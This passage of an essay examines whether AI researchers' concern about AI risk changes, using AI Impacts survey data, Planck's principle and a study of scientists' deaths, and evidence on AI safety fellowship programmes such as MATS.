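Field's respondents may also differ from the researchers who ignored the email, because people who choose to attend or respond can be very unusual. For example, the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares polled started with a median estimate of 40–60%, about ten times what AI researchers had given for nearly the same question.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has worked harder to avoid this problem. It emails everyone it can find who has recently published at leading AI conferences, pays respondents, and describes the subject only as the future of AI progress. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2022 and 2023 results and compare them with those from 2016. The 2022 survey closed in August, before ChatGPT's release, and the 2023 survey opened in October, five months after Hinton's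 warning.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean chance | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share who gave at least a 10% chance | – | 48% | 38% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Share who wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more | 49% | 68% | 70% |

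The median figure for extremely bad outcomes did not change after Hinton's and Bengio's reversals, and the other figures for such outcomes fell. They should have risen if the reversals had persuaded a large part of the field. Support for safety research had grown a great deal, but nearly all of the growth came before the reversals, and the last two points of growth are well within the margin of error.

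The fall in the share who gave at least 10% is too large to be sampling error, but it could partly reflect who answered. In 2023 the researchers invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, although authors from the original two answered much as the others did. More respondents also completed the survey, 95% in 2023 compared with 73% in 2022. If unworried people had been more likely to give up in 2022, keeping them in 2023 would have lowered the average.

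ChatGPT came out between the surveys and could have moved opinion in either direction, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. It probably helped bring forward the expected date of human-level AI by 13 years. The same kind of change alarmed Bengio but not the average respondent. Some people surveyed may have found a helpful chatbot reassuring. The average chance respondents gave to extremely good outcomes also fell slightly, so researchers may have begun to see advanced AI as a more ordinary technology. Without the reversals, concern might have fallen further.

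The surveys also could not have detected a modest effect. If 2% of researchers had followed Hinton and raised their estimates above 10%, the share in the table would have risen by two points, less than the comparison's margin of error of about 4.5 points. But 2% of the roughly 20,000 authors AI Impacts wrote to in 2023 is 400 people, four times as many as Gates interviewed. So the surveys are good evidence against a mass conversion by October 2023, but a famous researcher's reversal could still have persuaded more people than any programme of interviews has reached.

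The anonymous surveys also measured researchers' private views, so if Hinton mainly made it safer for worried researchers to speak up, the results would not show it.

### How much depends on the question

Grace and colleagues asked about extinction in several ways, and the answers varied as much with the wording as they did between years. They asked some respondents for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others for the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. The second figure should not be higher than the first, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

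The mean also varied within the same survey, depending on the question. When respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, they gave extremely bad outcomes an average of 9%. When Grace and colleagues asked directly about extinction or disempowerment, the average was 16.2%. That seven-point gap is larger than the fall from 2022 to 2023. Comparing the two years is still fair because the question was the same, but comparing figures from different surveys requires checking the wording.

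Some critics suspect that worried people were more likely to take the survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) responds that only about 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought also gave a median of 5%. These figures answer the suspicion fairly well and are also relevant to Field's theory. Researchers who have barely thought about the risk generally do not dismiss it, and those who have thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures. Explaining the risk to researchers may therefore change how much attention they give it more than it changes their probability estimates.

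Grace and colleagues also found that many researchers agreed with a concern about AI without considering it urgent. They showed respondents Russell's argument that an advanced AI would give people exactly what they asked for instead of what they wanted. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI today. Hobbhahn encountered the same combination of views in person.

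There is little comparable evidence from later years. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as coming soon. In a 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 3% named existential risk as their main worry. That survey used a different question and had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for AI Impacts in 2023, so it can't show whether concern rose or fell. Both 2024 surveys predate the AI agent incidents of 2026.

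### Silence or self-interest

In a 2022 Twitter exchange, Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, gave different explanations for why concern had spread so slowly. Habryka thought it was very hard to convince people that their job does more harm than good. He quoted the remark that a man will not understand something if his salary depends on his not understanding it, and doubted that better arguments would overcome this.

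Bensinger thought salaries were only a small part of the explanation. Researchers could talk much more about advanced AI without coming close to resigning, and many could easily find other good jobs. He thought the bigger problem was that researchers who become worried do not tell their colleagues, so each one persuades few others. In his view, they stay quiet because the subject sounds like science fiction, colleagues may take it as an attack on the field, and scientists are not used to avoiding research because of what it might lead to decades later.

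A simple model shows how much silence could matter. Suppose that 100 researchers become worried, and that everyone who speaks up persuades one colleague, who then makes the same choice. If a share *q* of worried researchers speak up, the total number of converts eventually approaches

100 / (1 − *q*).

The total is 125 if 20% speak up and 500 if 80% do. These numbers are invented, and the model leaves out skeptics, who also talk to their colleagues. But if Bensinger is right, outreach should try both to make more converts and to make converts more willing to speak up.

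Bensinger proposed that worried people say bluntly what they think. He thought Stephen Hawking's careful warning in 2014 gave people the impression that the subject was dangerous to discuss. Elon Musk's remark the same year that AI was like "summoning the demon" sounded like a gaffe, but he was not disgraced for it, and other people started to talk. Bensinger's advice conflicts with Hobbhahn's experience that alarm puts researchers off, but they may be describing different audiences. Musk was making a subject acceptable to newspapers, while Hobbhahn was trying to keep a doctoral student's attention. A respected researcher can also be candid about a worry without being alarmist.

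The surveys support part of Bensinger's explanation. Researchers are more worried than they have usually sounded, since 38% of them privately give at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. But support for prioritising safety research rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, a period when Bensinger thought most converts were keeping quiet. Opinion can therefore change considerably without many public reversals.

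Habryka's explanation accounts less well for what people believe. It suggests that researchers in companies, who often earn more from AI, should be less worried than academics. Field's industry respondents were slightly more likely to call the risks overstated, but there seem to have been only 14 of them. Gates found no clear difference between the two groups, and in the much larger AI Impacts survey of 2022, researchers in industry were more worried. Careers seem to affect what people do more than what they believe. Hobbhahn's doctoral students could accept the argument without losing anything, but they might have lost publications and a job by acting on it.

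Both explanations also assume that the case for concern is good and that something stops researchers from accepting or repeating it. Michael Page, whose comment had prompted Habryka's, thought that nobody had laid out the case clearly enough to support such an extreme conclusion. Many of Gates's interviewees heard a clear version and gave reasons for rejecting it. Another participant in the discussion, who worked at a large technology company, offered the simpler explanation that colleagues there were too busy getting their systems to do anything useful to form ideas about the distant future.

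A survey could test Bensinger's explanation by asking researchers for their own estimate and their guess at a typical colleague's. If worried researchers are keeping quiet, most respondents should guess too low. Grace and colleagues asked a related question in 2023, and 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstanding AI research. But the question did not specify whose concerns, and many respondents were probably thinking of the public.

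## Whether newcomers change a field while its leaders hold out

AI researchers' support for safety research rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, before Hinton and Bengio raised the alarm and while LeCun was arguing against it. A field's opinion can evidently shift while some of its leaders hold out. The physicist Max Planck thought science usually changes this way. He wrote that a new scientific truth "does not triumph by convincing its opponents"; it triumphs because they eventually die and a new generation grows up with the idea.

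If Planck was right that a new scientific truth prevails because its opponents die and a new generation grows up familiar with it, outreach should target students rather than LeCun. But a generation can also grow up familiar with a mistake, so if students become more worried about AI than their professors, that alone is no evidence that the students are right.

### Age and the acceptance of new ideas

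Planck's remark implies that older scientists accept new theories more slowly. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested this in 1978 using British scientists' responses to Darwin's theory of evolution, and found that age explained less than 10% of the variation in acceptance.

Even an effect of that size could be useful to a campaigner. If half the scientists in a field are young, and 66% of the young and 34% of the old accept a new theory, age explains about 10% of the variation in acceptance. The young would be the better audience, but about a third of the older scientists would accept the theory too.

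Older scientists sometimes accept a new theory before younger ones do. Peter Messeri found in 1988 that this had happened with geologists and plate tectonics. Perhaps a geologist with a secure post risks less by backing an unorthodox theory, much as Hinton found it easier to speak out near retirement.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) write in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* that tests of Planck's claim about established scientists have given it little support. They point out that revolutionary theories are rare and that scientists who resist one after it emerges have a great deal to lose. Leaders may have more power over everyday science, where no single result settles which approach is best. The dispute about AI risk is more like everyday science in this respect, because neither side has evidence that would force the other to give in.

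### What happened when eminent life scientists died

To measure how much leaders hold newcomers back, Azoulay and colleagues studied what happened to research topics after a leading scientist died. They started with 12,935 elite life scientists, identified mainly by funding, citations, patents, prizes and membership of national academies. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

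Comparing topics with and without a dominant figure would be misleading, because the best scientists may choose the most promising topics. A death usually removes a scientist for reasons unrelated to the topic's prospects. This is clearest for the 41% who died suddenly, since someone with a long illness could have arranged a succession. The results were similar whether or not the death was sudden.

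The economists defined topics using the papers that the scientist had published as last author in the five years before death. In the life sciences, the last author is normally the head of the laboratory. For each of these papers, an algorithm found others with similar keywords, titles and abstracts, and each set became one small field. For example, it found 72 papers related to a 1998 paper from Ira Herskowitz's laboratory on how yeast forms spores. The algorithm ignored citations and co-authorship, so a field could include people who had never had contact with the scientist.

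This produced 3,076 fields that had lost a star. For comparison, the economists built 31,142 fields in the same way around papers by stars who were still alive. Each of these papers appeared in the same journal and year as a dead star's paper and had a similar number of authors and citations. The two stars' ages differed by no more than five years. One of the papers matched to Herskowitz's was about hepatitis C. Before the deaths, the two groups of fields grew and shrank in much the same way.

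Most of the fields were already shrinking when the star died, so the question was whether they shrank more slowly than the others. In simplified form, the effect of a death is

(papers after ÷ papers before, where the star died) ÷ (papers after ÷ papers before, where the star lived) − 1.

Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders, meaning scientists who had never written a paper with the star, published 8.6% more than expected, which isn't necessarily more than before. If outsiders' output fell from 100 papers to 76 while a comparison group's fell from 100 to 70, the effect would still be 0.76 / 0.70 − 1 = 8.6%.

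The star's former co-authors published 20.7% less. They had written only about 11% of the papers, so the field's total output still rose by about 5%, though that estimate is imprecise. The outsiders' gain was largest among the most highly cited papers, while the number of little-cited papers didn't rise.

Most of this extra work came from scientists who had previously done little or nothing in the field. These newcomers were not necessarily young, and few were established rivals of the star. They worked on the field's central questions, but drew on newer research from elsewhere and seldom cited the star. Future stars were especially likely to be among them.

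This supports Planck only in part. The newcomers' papers generally did not overturn what the field believed, and the economists measured what scientists worked on, not whether anyone's opinion changed. The newcomers also published no more in total than before, so they were moving effort from other subjects. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young. Little changed when older ones died, perhaps because they had already lost some of their influence over the field.

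### How eminent scientists and their allies deter newcomers

The stars rarely kept outsiders away by blocking their grants or papers. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on grant review panels for the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and another three edited journals. But outsiders moved in mostly after the death of an especially eminent star. Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders avoid a topic because they don't want to challenge a famous figure in it.

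After a star's death, the star's allies could also limit who entered the field. Fewer outsiders entered when the star's co-authors sat on grant panels, wrote many journal editorials (a sign of being an editor) or held much of the field's funding. Fewer also entered close-knit fields, where members mostly worked with each other. These comparisons are less reliable than the main result, because fields with powerful allies may differ in other ways and some of the differences in entry could be due to chance.

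A skeptic as famous as LeCun might therefore discourage students from working on AI risk without doing anything to stop them. But the life scientists deterred people from entering their own topics, and LeCun's topic is world models. The study is better evidence that he would deter people with rival ideas about world models than that he would deter people who want to study AI safety.

The finding about allies is more useful for outreach. Even if LeCun changed his mind, students who wanted to work on safety would still need other people to hire them, review their papers and fund their research. A skeptic's mid-career colleagues make many of those decisions, and outreach to the skeptic's "followers" will miss them if it targets only students.

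AI safety researchers can avoid some of these gatekeepers because they have their own funders. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports more than $150 million in 2025 spending by the team that tries to bring people into the field. A student with a grant from such a funder needs less approval from skeptical professors. But Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to keep control where research requires very expensive equipment. The most advanced AI models require such equipment, so the companies that own these models may be more important gatekeepers than any professor.

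### When an idea spreads beyond its first supporters

Newcomers can fill a topic with good papers without changing what the rest of the field thinks. To change that, their ideas have to spread to other people. In simulations by Watts and Dodds, it usually mattered little who started a cascade, and the result depended on a critical mass of people who adopt an idea as soon as one of their contacts does.

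These easily influenced people also have to be connected to each other for the idea to spread through the whole group. People who are harder to persuade then adopt it once enough of their own contacts have. If the easily influenced people are too few or too scattered, the idea stops within a step or two of where it began.

The number of contacts people have strongly affects this, because at the 18% threshold a single adopter persuades only people with five contacts or fewer. If contacts are distributed at random and average three per person, 92% of people have five or fewer. If the average is ten, only 7% do, so a single adopter will persuade hardly anyone. But if people have too few contacts, the network breaks into separate pieces and the idea can't spread between them.

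This suggests directing outreach at a laboratory or reading group in which several people would take AI risk seriously if one of them did. Ten such people in one building may be more useful to reach than ten at different universities. The simulations make this look easier than it is, because nobody in them drops an idea after adopting it. Real people can lose interest, and many of the doctoral students Hobbhahn spoke to agreed with him and then carried on with their existing work.

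### What training programmes publish about their results

Students mainly enter AI safety through fellowships, which are usually a few months of supervised research. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reports that 2,000 to 2,500 people are expected to finish technical fellowships in 2026. For comparison, AI Impacts found about 20,000 recent authors to survey at leading AI venues in 2023. Some people take several fellowships, and many fellows never publish at those venues, but this many fellows could noticeably change who works in the field within a few years.

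MATS, a nonprofit that pairs fellows with experienced researchers, describes itself as the largest of these programmes. When its director, Ryan Kidd, was raising money for 2026, he gave these figures:

- MATS had 446 alumni after three and a half years.
- Of those who took part before 2025, 80% were working on AI safety.
- About 10% had founded an AI safety organisation or team.
- Each additional fellow would cost $40,800.

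In 2026 MATS moved from two cohorts a year to three, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. Its 12-week summer programme offered a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 of computing, housing, meals and travel (*Apply to MATS Summer 2026*).

The employment figure depends on when it is measured and what counts as AI safety work. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers 36 fellows who stayed on for further research. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, but many of them were doing independent research, and only 6% of the 36 had jobs at technical safety organisations. Another 17% had not found work. Some may have found it later, which would help explain the higher figure for all alumni.

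In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, three alumni said they were working on making AI more capable. Two of them were working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model) at Anthropic, and one of those two described the job as both alignment and pretraining.

### Why nobody knows how many fellows would have come anyway

None of these figures measures a counterfactual effect. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, examined what 17 programmes publish about their results. None had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims.

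People who apply for AI safety fellowships are unusually likely to enter the field even without one. In one MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Someone willing to do three months of unpaid AI safety research would probably have entered the field another way.

How much this matters is easy to see from the cost. Suppose that 80% of new fellows go on to work in AI safety, as MATS's earlier alumni did. A hundred fellows cost about $4.1 million, and the price of each additional researcher depends on how many would have joined the field anyway:

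| Would have joined anyway | Additional researchers per 100 fellows | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | $51,000 |
| 60% | 20 | $204,000 |
| 75% | 5 | $816,000 |

The published figures are compatible with every row.

A fellowship may also change who does the work without adding a researcher, if the fellow gets a post that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled. Thomas-Walters found no programme that had published anything on this. When MATS asked its alumni in a 2025 survey how the programme had helped them, 32 named research or technical skill and 30 named a stronger résumé. Skill makes people more useful, while a stronger résumé mainly helps them beat other applicants, though it also saves employers some of the work of finding good people.

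In a comment on her article, Kidd wrote that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into the field as fast as possible, rather than recruit people who would never have come. If all 80 would have joined anyway but the programme brought them in a year sooner, the field gains 80 years of research at about $51,000 per year. But the evidence for the speed-up also comes from alumni themselves. In MATS's survey, 10% said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

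Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who were barely accepted with those who were narrowly rejected. Programmes already score applicants, and anyone can check later whether a person works on AI safety. The comparison is fair if people near the cutoff are nearly interchangeable, and MATS (2026) has some evidence that they are. According to an unsigned analysis of its selection data, information from applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort.

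Someone who had worked with another programme, ML4Good, objected that a comparison at the cutoff would miss most of the benefit, because the best three people in a cohort may achieve more than all the rest. When another commenter raised a similar point, Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points are reasonable, and the comparison can't show which is right. A funder could use it to decide whether to pay for ten more places, but not whether the whole programme is worth having.

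### Whether the programmes reach skeptics' students

These figures don't include how many fellows came from a skeptical professor's lab, or how worried they were about AI when they applied. Most of the indirect evidence suggests that the programmes attract people who are already interested. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the roughly 2,200 people who applied for summer 2026 had applied before. MATS made about 120 offers. Its application form asks about earlier involvement in AI safety, and the references that best predicted selection came from AI safety organisations. Jamie Bernardi, who ran an introductory course on AI safety, wrote that people take it "because they're already interested in the topic".

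This makes sense for a programme that wants good researchers quickly, but it is a poor way to reach the undecided. A doctoral student who has picked up LeCun's opinion from colleagues is unlikely to apply, and would probably lose out to an applicant with a reference from a safety organisation.

University groups reach people earlier. In 2023 Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. A quarter listed a university group among their top four influences. But Coefficient Giving was asking about projects it had funded, and it found some respondents through those projects. It also surveyed hardly anyone who had attended a group and then lost interest, so the result doesn't show how often the groups persuade people.

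The career stories published with the survey show more clearly what the groups do. Adam Kaufman, who works at the safety organisation Redwood Research, had thought from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening, but did not expect it in his lifetime. A reading group at Harvard and the progress of language models convinced him that it was urgent. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker, had worried about human-level AI since high school without knowing that anybody worked on the problem. Like Bengio, both already accepted much of the argument. Hobbhahn became interested more by accident, when somebody handed him Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in his first week at university.

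These students formed their views before they had a doctoral supervisor, so groups like this mostly reach people who aren't yet anyone's followers, rather than winning over a skeptic's. To find out whether fellowships also change the minds of researchers who work under skeptics, programmes could ask applicants how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and what their supervisor thinks of the subject, then ask again a year later.

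### Whether people close to a skeptic share the skeptic's view

LeCun did not sign the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, but several people close to him did. The signatories include four researchers at New York University, where LeCun is a professor: Samuel Bowman, He He, Mengye Ren and Tim Rudner. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who did his doctorate partly under LeCun, also signed, as did Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind, who had been a postdoctoral researcher with LeCun. Signatories from Berkeley, Jordan's university, include Russell, Steinhardt, Dawn Song, Anca Dragan and the statistician Will Fithian.

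Jordan's former trainees disagree about AI risk. Bengio, who is worried about it, was a postdoctoral researcher with him in the early 1990s. Ng, who compared such worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars, was his doctoral student. Hinton is also worried, but LeCun, who was a postdoctoral researcher with him, is skeptical.

Working with a skeptic evidently doesn't prevent people from worrying about AI. It may still make worry less common, and a list of signatories can't rule that out because it omits everyone who refused or was never asked. Colleagues are also a weak test of a skeptic's influence, since Russell had formed his own views long before 2023 and Bowman was working partly for Anthropic when he signed.

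Leaders and their staff may tend to agree, judging by where the signatories worked. About 20 of the first 200 people on the list gave Google DeepMind as an employer, and one gave Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had signed near the top. His staff may have followed his lead or felt freer to sign because he had. But DeepMind was founded to build superhuman AI and had long attracted people who took the idea seriously, so the two companies' staff could have differed before either leader took a position.

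A better test would use the method of the star-death study. Researchers could list everyone who finished a doctorate with a prominent skeptic, match each of them with someone who studied a similar topic in the same year under a supervisor with no public position, and survey both groups anonymously. If the skeptics' former students were no less worried than the others, that would suggest supervisors' opinions matter much less than people assume.

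The 2023 survey's median estimate of 5% suggests that few researchers put the risk as low as LeCun does, though many may share his lack of urgency.

### How long generational change takes

Even if Planck was right, the process he described is slow. In the star-death study, outsiders needed about five years after the star's death to make up for the papers that the star's co-authors stopped writing. LeCun is 66 and runs a new company. A student who starts a doctorate in 2026 may not lead a research group until the late 2030s.

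Many people who worry about AI think that is too late. A commenter on Thomas-Walters's article suggested choosing one round of fellows by lottery from the best applicants, which would measure the programme's effect properly. Kidd objected that "we only have a few years" before AI matches people's general abilities, and that the most important results, such as new organisations, take 6 to 18 months to appear. Thomas-Walters replied that her comparison needs only existing records, so it would not delay anyone.

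People who expect advanced AI later have more reason to rely on students. If the 2023 survey's date of 2047 is right, today's students have two decades to become professors, reviewers and laboratory heads, but that forecast is three years old and AI has advanced quickly since.

New researchers can do useful work long before they run anything. Hobbhahn took part in MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, without needing to change any skeptic's mind. He says Apollo would not exist without the programme. But new researchers need supervision, and Żurek reports that experienced mentors are much scarcer than promising juniors. A worried professor who already runs a laboratory could start supervising them immediately, so anyone who shares Kidd's forecast has a reason to approach established researchers even if the most famous skeptics never change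 their minds.
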